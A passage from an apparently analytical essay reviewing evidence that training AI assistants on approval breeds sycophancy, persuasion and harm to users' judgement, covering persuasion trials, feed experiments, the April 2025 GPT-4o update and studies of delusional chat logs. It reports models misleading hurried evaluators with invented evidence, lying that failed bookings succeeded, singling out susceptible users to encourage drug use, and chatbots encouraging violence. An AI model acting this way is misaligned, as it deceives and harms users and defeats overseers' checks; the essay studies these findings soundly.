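|---|---|
| *First experiment (1,290 people)* | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| AI instructed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Warning that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI instructed to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |
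| *Second experiment (903 people)* | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| A single tailored message | 11.8 |
| Conversation about an unrelated subject | 1.4 |

Only the version without facts did much worse than the standard conversation. It relied more on stories and appeals to empathy, and had about a third of the effect. People also changed their minds in a debate and after a warning, so warmth and apparent neutrality were evidently not essential. People who trusted AI more moved further, but in pooled data from three experiments even those with fairly low trust moved about 11 points more than the control group.

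These results support Mercier's claim that people respond to good arguments, including on subjects where many psychologists thought facts were useless. The effect also held among people who called the theory very important to their understanding of the world. But most participants were still believers afterwards. In the second experiment, average confidence after the standard conversation was about 66, and 23% of those who had started above the midpoint ended below it. The first experiment could not reliably detect differences between versions smaller than about six or seven points, so a friendly manner might still help a little.

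In all these conversations, the researchers had chosen people who believed the theories and instructed the AI to argue against those beliefs. Proponents of the argument from optimisation reply that good results under such instructions are little evidence about a system trained to please. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite instruction in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. In three experiments, 2,724 Americans discussed a theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for it or against it. A version without its usual safeguards raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version performed similarly. Participants rated the AI more favourably when it had argued for the conspiracy theory.

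The preference for the conspiracy-promoting AI is a reason to worry about training on ratings, though the researchers did not train a model on them. More encouragingly, a further conversation corrected the false beliefs the AI had produced, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. If people respond mainly to facts, a system that can't invent them is at a disadvantage when it argues for something false. That disadvantage is smaller when true facts support both sides, as with Chandra and colleagues' flattering but factual bot.

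### Experiments with ranked feeds

In the simulations of user tampering, a recommender learned to polarise users whom the researchers had made easy to polarise. Experiments with real users have had mixed results, and the largest found very little change in opinion.

Around the American election of 2020, academics working with Meta replaced the usual ranked feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one for a random group of consenting users (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). The study lasted three months and covered 23,391 people on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram. Users with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. There was no significant difference between the two groups in how polarised they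 were or how much they knew about politics.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a companion experiment with more than 23,000 Facebook users. The researchers showed them about a third less content from sources that shared their politics, again for three months. None of eight planned measures of political attitudes changed detectably.

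In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a video site with real YouTube videos. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, they gave some viewers balanced recommendations and others heavily one-sided ones. The one-sided recommendations had only limited effects on viewers' policy views. The researchers argued that anyone who blames algorithms for polarisation now carries the burden of proof, but they also noted that such experiments can't detect small effects.

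Two studies on X, formerly Twitter, found more of an effect. In one, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 users during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or contempt for democratic norms, and moved them up or down the feed. After ten days, feelings towards the other party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, becoming colder among people who saw more of these posts and warmer among those who saw fewer.

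In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on several current issues. Those who switched the other way did not become less conservative. This may be partly because the ranked feed had led them to follow new accounts, which they kept following after switching.

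This asymmetry weakens the sceptical reading of the 2020 experiments. Most of their participants had used ranked feeds for years, so switching off the ranking could show only whether its effects disappeared within three months, and could miss any lasting ones. The experiments also changed only the participants' feeds, while their friends and the journalists and politicians they followed kept using ranked feeds.

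Short trials can also miss slow effects. Suppose a feed makes people more hostile by 0.05 points a week on a 100-point scale, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 25. With 10,000 people in each group, a simple comparison will usually miss a difference smaller than about one point. After 12 weeks the groups differ by only 0.6 points, so the trial probably detects no effect. If the drift continues at the same rate, it reaches 26 points in ten years. It may well level off long before then, but a three-month trial can't show whether it will.

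The null results are still evidence against claims that feeds quickly transform people's politics. Anyone who argues that the effects are slow should say how large they expect them to be, so that a longer study could prove the claim wrong. All five studies mainly measured opinions and feelings. A person can become more hostile without becoming worse at judging evidence, so even the larger effects on X don't establish premise 5.

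### Is the alarm itself disrespectful?

In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) examine warnings against treating AI systems as though they had human qualities. They accept that some users have been seriously harmed and that companies have a duty of care. But they object that institutions now presume that anyone who has long, personal conversations with an AI is confused, and treat that person's account of the experience as a symptom.

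Their main example is OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026, which affected an estimated 800,000 users. Many protested that something in the conversations had mattered to them. Commentators then cited the protests as evidence of dangerous dependence. A user in this position can't easily defend herself, because each objection looks like further proof that she needs help.

Bye and Kuhlmann say that these costs fall most heavily on people whose ways of thinking and socialising already attract suspicion, such as autistic users. Some of them find that a chatbot lets them work through ideas without having to read faces or hide their own manner. Without it, isolated users may have no one to talk to. Users who expect disapproval may also stop describing good experiences, so researchers hear mostly about bad ones.

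Bye and Kuhlmann argue that regulators and companies discredit users as a side effect of trying to avoid blame for harm, and they don't accuse anyone of planning it. Their argument resembles the one about approval, because the institutions pursue a narrow aim and damage something they weren't measuring.

The objection has less force against the arguments from optimisation and agreement than against the warnings it was written to answer. Neither argument assumes that users are foolish or think their chatbot is a person. In the models of constant agreement, the user reasons perfectly by design, and Nguyen's account applies to professors as much as to anyone else. Warning people about a source's bias need not insult them, as when a newspaper discloses who paid for a survey.

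If a user's satisfaction with an assistant counts as evidence that it has corrupted her judgement, and her dissatisfaction counts as evidence that it is harmful, no report from her could count in its favour. People who argue that assistants corrupt judgement therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on interpreting her approval, such as whether her beliefs turn out to be true or how well she judges arguments without the assistant. Her testimony should carry a lot of weight on whether the conversations help her think or make her less lonely, but less on whether her partner is manipulative, since she may have got that idea from the assistant.

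Rare harms still matter when a product has hundreds of millions of users. If one in 10,000 of a product's 500 million users came to serious harm each year, that would be 50,000 people. Preventing this would justify a great deal of effort, even if Mercier were right about almost everyone else. But rare benefits also add up across that many users, and a small chance of harm for each user doesn't show that people's judgement is getting worse in general.

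It also makes blanket suspicion hard to justify. Suppose one user in 1,000 is developing a dangerous false belief, and a company's warning system detects 90% of such users but also flags 5% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it will flag 90 who are in danger and 4,995 who are not, so about 98% of the people it flags will be flagged wrongly. Briefly suggesting that they check with somebody else would do those people little harm. Ending their conversations or telling them they are deluded would do much more. Bye and Kuhlmann point out that doctors who prescribe addictive drugs assess each patient's risk and don't presume that all of them are compromised.

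## Does training for approval reward influence over truth?

In the experiments that weakened conspiracy beliefs, the AI argued for the truth because researchers instructed it to. Training on ratings includes no such instruction, so its effect on accuracy depends on what raters reward. Proponents of the argument from optimisation predict that as selection for approval gets stronger, a model becomes more agreeable or convincing faster than it becomes more accurate. Sceptics expect raters to notice errors and mark them down, so approval and accuracy rise together.

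The two sides disagree mainly about cases where the pleasing answer differs from the correct one, such as when a user states a false belief. To settle the disagreement, researchers have to measure approval and accuracy separately.

### What raters prefer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five adjusted their answers to suit the user. They praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and their accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer. When users asked whether it was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. These models are now obsolete, but researchers still use the same tests.

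To find out whether human ratings were partly responsible, Sharma, Tong and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and how well they matched the user's beliefs. The researchers fitted a statistical model to predict the workers' choices from these features, and it was right about 71% of the time on new pairs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and the workers also favoured truthful replies.

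"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used prompts based on 266 common misconceptions to compare replies that endorsed the misconception with replies that corrected it. The preference model used to train Claude 2 rated a persuasive endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually rated corrections that explained the mistake above endorsements, but on the hardest misconceptions it still favoured the endorsement 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The comparison was deliberately difficult, since each endorsement was the best of 4,096 attempts and the workers could not look anything up.

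A reply that matches a user's beliefs may be right, because users often are. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated justified from unjustified agreement. They used a language model to grade replies in HH-RLHF and two other datasets, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena contains votes by members of the public on replies to their own prompts, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries.

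| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred reply agreed less | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The preference for agreement was weak overall and often strongest where agreement was appropriate. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, for example, it was about 14 points when users made valid factual claims. But on morals and relationships, which include questions such as whether a partner's silence is manipulation, Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement with invalid claims by 23 points, compared with 3 in HH-RLHF and −2 in Community Alignment.

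The differences between datasets suggest that ratings depend on who gives them and how researchers ask for them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjectured that ratings favour agreement most when people rate replies to their own prompts, because they may share the misconceptions in those prompts. The Chatbot Arena result fits this conjecture, but the datasets also differ in many other ways.

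*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that asking which of two replies is better inevitably confuses quality with agreeableness, so no amount of preference data can solve the problem. The near-zero difference in Community Alignment counts against this, since its annotators also chose between replies. Changing how the data is collected might remove a bias that more data of the same kind won't.

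### How selection amplifies a small preference

A six-point preference sounds harmless, but training can turn it into a large change in behaviour. Shapira and his co-authors analysed training that maximises a reward while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the trained model gives reply *y* with probability

P(*y*) ∝ P₀(*y*) · e^(β*r*(*y*)),

where P₀ is its original probability, *r* is its reward and β is the optimisation pressure. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model agrees with a user's false belief half the time, and that raters choose an agreeing reply over a correcting one 56% of the time. Under the usual formula for preference models, the agreeing reply then scores 0.24 higher. With β = 1, the trained model agrees 56% of the time. With β = 5 it agrees 77% of the time, and with β = 10 it agrees 92% of the time.

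Now suppose the raters also value accuracy, enough that they would choose the correction 60% of the time if accuracy were all they cared about. The correction then scores 0.16 higher overall, and training with β = 10 reduces agreement from 50% to 16%. The raters like agreement as much as in the previous case, but strong optimisation now makes the model much less sycophantic instead of much more.

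Shapira and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Training increases agreement with false beliefs exactly when, among the model's original replies, agreement is positively correlated with e^(β*r*). If the original model almost never agrees with a false belief, training has little to amplify. Heavy tails are a problem here too, because under strong pressure a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can outweigh all the others, even if agreeing replies score worse on average.

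The researchers then measured how often real preference models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion or an unjustified objection, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available preference models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of these prompts. The researchers also had a model generate several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Generating more replies to choose from increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the rest, so the sceptics were right about most prompts in this test. But a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning was still more sycophantic overall than the version before that training, so less sycophancy on most prompts does not guarantee less on average.

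The 2023 study had also found mixed results. Using Claude 2's preference model to choose the best of up to 32 replies made answers less likely to follow users' wrong suggestions or repeat their mistakes. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. The same preference model can therefore reduce or increase sycophancy, depending on the prompts, the starting model and the selection method.

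### When raters cannot check

Raters can only mark down errors they detect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes errors harder to detect. One model chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs. The researchers gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them, and gave 10 students who could program ten minutes to test each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

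The readers judged two versions of the question-answering model, which Wen and colleagues had trained using different preference models. One preference model was based on human judgements of similar arguments, and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to build a preference model for them. In a pilot study, people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

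| | Answers, trained on judgements of arguments | Answers, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the first preference model, evaluators did worse than if they had tossed a coin.

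Before training, the question-answering model's errors were often easy to spot, for example because it defended one answer at first and the other by the end. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and supported by invented or selectively quoted evidence. The programming model began to write more tangled code with fewer separate functions. Evaluators struggled to follow the logic and relied on their own tests, which some incorrect programs passed.

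Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the errors. Training as such doesn't explain them either, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of approval, the models became more accurate and were far less misleading when wrong.

Three minutes may have been too short. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or fragments of words, which would take most people about a quarter of an hour to read. Evaluators with enough time might have caught many more errors. The models were also small, and the programming reward ignored the harder tests by design. But that reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63). The results therefore apply best to raters in a hurry, including most people who press a thumbs-up button.

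### Singling out susceptible users

A model usually has little information about paid evaluators, but users reveal a lot about themselves while they talk to it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined what a model might learn to do with that information. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

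In one scenario, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking software failed and the user could not see the failure. Simulated users tended to give poor ratings when told about the error, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another scenario, the assistant learned to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, because those users rewarded encouragement. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

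Williams and colleagues acknowledged that many real users would prefer honest advice, so they repeated the drug-use scenario and others like it with only a small share of users who rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when that share was 2%, the model learned to identify those users from background information and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The other 98% offered no protection because the model could tell the two groups apart and give each the replies it approved of. If the model had to give everyone the same reply, encouraging drug use would lose far more approval than it gained.

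This kind of behaviour is easy to miss. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A developer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Removing visibly harmful conversations from the training data had mixed results. In the booking scenario, it stopped the model from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to recognise as misconduct.

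The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers decided how the susceptible ones would rate each kind of reply. The results therefore show how training responds to such users, not how many exist. Williams and colleagues also called one of their scenarios unrealistic, because simulated users who followed harmful advice then had a good experience and rated the assistant well. The results still undermine one sceptical argument, that a sensible majority of raters will keep a model honest with everyone.

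### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months after that paper appeared, a similar training signal contributed to a fault in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

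The update also changed how OpenAI used other feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Thumbs-up ratings had probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

The company released the update after automatic tests of the model's behaviour looked good and a small number of trial users liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the users' positive response than to the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

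By Sunday 27 April, the company could see the fault from early usage and feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

This is the clearest case of the mechanism in a deployed product, and nobody intended it. OpenAI's guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But the evidence about the cause is incomplete. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, so its account does not isolate the effect of the ratings. Sceptics can also point out that people noticed the problem within days, but the approval measured before release had favoured the faulty version, and staff had to look beyond that measure to correct the problem.

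OpenAI planned to correct its focus on short-term feedback by giving much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should penalise advice that people regret a week later. But long-term satisfaction is still a measure of approval, and a system rewarded for users' later responses can also increase its reward by changing the users, as the simulated recommenders did.

### Agreement without human approval

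Preference-based training cannot be the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 model versions from five families. Each family included a base model, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether base models were sycophantic.

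Yao and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to a common measure, the share of answers a model changes when a user disagrees. Suppose one model assigns the right answer 18 times the probability of a wrong one, and another assigns it only twice the probability. A user then suggests the wrong answer to both. The first model's ratio falls tenfold, to 1.8, but it keeps its answer because the ratio is still above 1. The second model changes its answer after a much smaller fall, to 0.8. Counting changed answers would make the second model look more easily influenced.

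The researchers therefore measured how far each suggestion moved a model as well as whether its answer changed. Every base model gave some weight to a claim placed before the question, and a professor's claim moved it more than an unreliable person's. Models apparently learn this deference from ordinary text, where it often makes sense. Giving in during a conversation came from further training instead. When a user objected without offering a reason or an alternative, base models mostly kept their answers, but every version with further training abandoned its answer more often than its base model did. If the user named an alternative, most of the later versions gave up firmly held answers about as often as ones they had barely preferred, which looks more like compliance than a response to evidence.

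Some of the versions that gave in had been trained on example responses but had not yet had preference-based training. Direct training on ratings is therefore not necessary for this behaviour. Ratings may still contribute indirectly, because developers sometimes take example responses from models already trained on ratings.

Developers can also replace human raters with a language model that grades replies against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make such a judge favour sycophancy. They had a language model write the criteria without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony included rewarding replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

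The researchers trained copies of a small Llama model on each set of criteria, and other copies on criteria that favoured the opposite of each value. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately with users in 39.9% of test conversations, and the second in 36.9%. This gap had grown steadily from 0.3 points after ten steps to 3 points. With randomly chosen values, the effect was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. A badly worded goal can therefore reward agreement even if no human rater enjoys being flattered, though the effect here was modest.

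Information given to a model after training can also make it more sycophantic. In tests of 14 models, adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven points. A company that tests its model without such profiles may underestimate how sycophantic it will be with users whose details it has stored.

### Systems instructed to persuade

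A model can also win approval by changing users' minds. Experiments on political persuasion show how effective language models can be when persuasion is the goal. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that, in large experiments Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025, a model's persuasiveness depended mainly on how many facts it provided. Tailoring messages to each person had only small effects, and model size was not a main factor either.

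A later preprint, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders. British participants rated a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the 56 elite debaters did, including four world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and could win cash prizes.

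The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had since received eight hours of coaching. In a separate test with real money, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

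These results support Mercier's view that people respond to information, but they also show a way to exploit that response. A reader can't check 300 words of claims before the next message arrives. If the number of claims persuades her regardless of how many are true, a system can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. Keeping to accurate information did make the model less persuasive when it promoted conspiracy theories, so a model optimised to persuade would benefit from dropping that restriction whenever it argued for something false.

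The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show that current models can write very persuasive replies, so training for approval could produce such replies if raters favour the ones that convince them. But the researchers instructed their models to persuade, so the results cannot show that training on ratings would produce the same skill by accident. A larger change of opinion on a policy is also not necessarily a change for the worse.

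### An experiment that could decide more

Some kinds of training have clearly increased approval without increasing accuracy. The best evidence with real people comes from Wen and colleagues' study of hurried evaluators, and the GPT-4o update suggests that training on users' ratings can have the same effect in a commercial product. The evidence that models learn to target susceptible users comes only from simulations. Selection for approval has made models less sycophantic where raters could recognise a correct answer and valued it enough. How often each outcome occurs when real users rate their own conversations is unknown.

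A better experiment would train copies of one model that differ only in the source of the feedback. Users would rate the first copy's replies to their own questions. Independent raters with search tools and plenty of time would rate the second copy's replies. The third copy would learn from checked answers instead of opinions. The researchers would train each copy at several levels of optimisation pressure, then have new people use it on questions with known answers. Some of these people should hold false beliefs about the questions and others true ones, because a model that contradicted everyone would also look less sycophantic.

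If the proponents are right, stronger training on users' ratings will keep raising approval after accuracy has stopped improving, and the model will agree more and more with users who are wrong. If the sceptics are right, accuracy will keep rising with approval, and the copy trained on users' ratings will do nearly as well as the one trained by careful raters. Researchers would need about 4,400 answers from each copy to reliably detect a difference of three percentage points in accuracy, assuming roughly half the answers were correct.

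Williams and colleagues avoided real users partly because such experiments are expensive and could harm people. Researchers could reduce the risk by asking harmless questions, such as which of two rivers is longer, and correcting every error afterwards. This would leave out the personal questions on which flattery probably does the most damage. But companies already test new models on random groups of users, and could get much of the missing evidence by adding questions with known answers to those trials.

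## Does users' judgement get worse?

Training for approval can make a model more flattering without making its users' judgement worse, since they may see through the flattery or forget it. Researchers therefore have to study the users themselves and distinguish three outcomes, each of which can occur without the others. The woman who asked about her partner's silence may come to believe something false about him. She may make a poorer decision, such as leaving him over a quarrel that an apology would have settled. Or she may become worse at working out for herself what the next quarrel means.

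### How often assistants take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Myra Cheng and five colleagues gave 11 language models 11,587 prompts. Some asked for everyday advice, and others described harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. The remaining 2,000 came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers then used a language model to check whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or wanted to do.

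The readers had blamed the poster in all 2,000 forum posts, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average. The Decoder describes one post about a person who left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had no bins.

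The 50% gap between models and human advisers in the 2025 preprint became 49% in the journal version. The 49% seems to be an average of percentage-point differences, not a ratio. On the advice questions, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. On the forum posts, the models' rate was 51% and the human rate was zero, because the researchers had chosen posts that readers condemned. On the harmful acts, the models' rate was 47%, and the article gives no human rate. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49. If the gap is measured in percentage points, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the advice questions.

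These rates exclude replies that took no clear side. A typical model took a side on only about 29% of the advice questions and 22% of the harmful acts, so it endorsed roughly a tenth of all the harmful acts. That is still a lot of support for acts like forgery, but much less than endorsing half of them.

### What one affirming reply changes

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults, and registered their analysis plans in advance. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel adapted from the forum. GPT-4o had sided with that person. Participants read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the forum that they were at fault, but they weren't told how the forum's readers had voted. In the other experiment, 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a model that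 either affirmed or disapproved of their behaviour.

Participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they felt and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows the average rating after affirmation minus the average after disapproval.

| Experiment | Feeling of being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, 804 people | +2.04 | −1.45 |
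| Imagined quarrel, 801 people | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, 800 people | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel. About 75% of those who had received disapproving replies from the AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones. This may be because the affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

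In the imagined quarrels, affirmation moved people away from the forum's verdict, which made their beliefs less accurate if the verdict was right. The experiment on people's own quarrels shows that an assistant can change how people see their own conduct, but not that it makes their view less accurate, because nobody independently judged who had been at fault. Some of the 800 participants had presumably behaved well, and for them the disapproving model was the misleading one.

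It is also unclear how much of each difference came from flattery, because the researchers compared affirmation with disapproval and had no neutral group. They had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. A one-point gap in confidence could mean that affirmation raised it by a point, that disapproval lowered it by a point, or that each contributed part of the gap.

The evidence about decisions has similar limits. Letters are closer to real behaviour than ratings are, but the researchers recorded what participants intended to do, not whether they later made peace with a friend or were glad they had. Each participant responded to only one reply or one short conversation. None of the three experiments tested whether people had become worse at judging a quarrel without help.

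### False beliefs and regretted messages in ordinary use

The experiments show what an affirming assistant can do to someone, but they can't show how often this happens. Sharma and colleagues tried to estimate that from the 1.5 million Claude conversations, which took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. They rated each conversation for three kinds of potential harm:

- Reality distortion potential means that the conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs about the world.
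- Value judgement distortion potential means that the user leaves moral judgements to the assistant, whose values could then replace the user's own.
- Action distortion potential means that the user leaves decisions or actions that depend on personal values to the assistant, such as what to write to an estranged sister.

The reality category corresponds to less accurate beliefs, and the other two concern decisions and the values behind them. The researchers say explicitly that their definitions concern outcomes, so none of the categories measures ability. If someone lets an assistant write a letter that misstates her views, her action is distorted even though she could have written a better letter herself.

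Each kind of potential could be absent, mild, moderate or severe. In a mild case of reality distortion, an assistant might let a wrong statistic pass. In a moderate case it might support a questionable belief, and in a severe one it might confirm a delusion about a government plot or invent information.

Severe potential was most common for reality distortion, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. The 8% rate for relationships and lifestyle is much higher partly because it also counts moderate potential and includes all three kinds.

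The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720. Some of these users had come to believe that intelligence agencies were watching them or that a dead person was alive and stalking them. They cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended. Signs of actual action distortion appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270. Typically, someone sent a partner or relative a message the assistant had drafted, and soon wrote back with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no signs of actual value judgement distortion.

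The paper describes these rates as probable lower bounds. A user who regrets a message may never tell the assistant, and one who doesn't realise that a belief is false can't report it. The initial screening also missed roughly a tenth of the relevant conversations.

But the rate could also be too high, because language models did the screening and rating. If the process wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, it would yield a rate of 0.05% even if nobody had been misled. In a validation test, more than 95% of the model's severity ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that check is too coarse to rule out such a small error rate. Language models also wrote the summaries of what users had done, and the researchers noticed that these weren't always faithful to the conversations.

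Even when a false belief is correctly identified, it may not have come from the assistant. People who already suspect their neighbours of spying may turn to a chatbot because of that suspicion. In the conversations with distortion potential, users often looked for confirmation and built on the replies, and rarely tested their beliefs against evidence. Chandra and colleagues simulated this kind of loop, but a single transcript can't show what the user would have believed without the assistant.

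### Is the problem growing?

Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. This was partly because more of the rated conversations concerned personal matters, but the share also rose within the high-risk subjects.

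The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But it happened over several months, and an effect of the models alone should have appeared at once. Users may have become more willing to confide in the assistant, or more vulnerable people may have begun to rate their conversations.

The trend could appear even if the number of distorting conversations did not rise. In an invented example, users rate 1,000 conversations a month. In 50 of them the assistant may have distorted the user's view of things, and in 400 the user is complaining that it failed at some task. If a better model removes 300 of these complaints, the total falls to 700, and the same 50 conversations make up about 7% of it instead of 5%. The researchers don't attribute the trend to any single cause.

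### What nineteen extreme cases can show

If serious harm is rare, a sample of ordinary users will contain few examples of it. Jared Moore and colleagues' *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* instead uses 391,562 messages collected from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot. Many of these people came from a support group, and some had already appeared in news stories. One had planned to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet. Another died by suicide during a conversation with the chatbot.

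The researchers developed 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, such as expressing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, and had a language model apply them. The model's agreement with human coders was 0.57, close to the 0.61 the coders reached among themselves, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy, and in about 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. Conversations tended to continue much longer after a message that expressed romantic interest or friendship. Moore and colleagues point out that such messages could prolong a conversation or result from the user's intense involvement.

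These logs can't show how common delusions are among chatbot users, because the researchers included only logs with evidence of them. They also can't show that sycophancy caused the delusions. If chatbots also flatter ordinary users in 80% of messages, that rate doesn't explain why these 19 people were harmed and others weren't. To find out, researchers would need logs from people who talked to the same chatbots for just as long and came to no harm.

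A sample like this can show that certain things happen at all. One genuine log of a chatbot encouraging violence after thousands of messages is enough to show a developer that this can happen. Journalists had independently checked some of the events, so the transcripts aren't the only evidence. Psychiatrists usually define a delusion as a fixed belief that doesn't change in response to contrary evidence, so these users may also have lost some ability to judge. But nobody had tested them before they started using chatbots, and some may already have been vulnerable.

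### Working without the assistant

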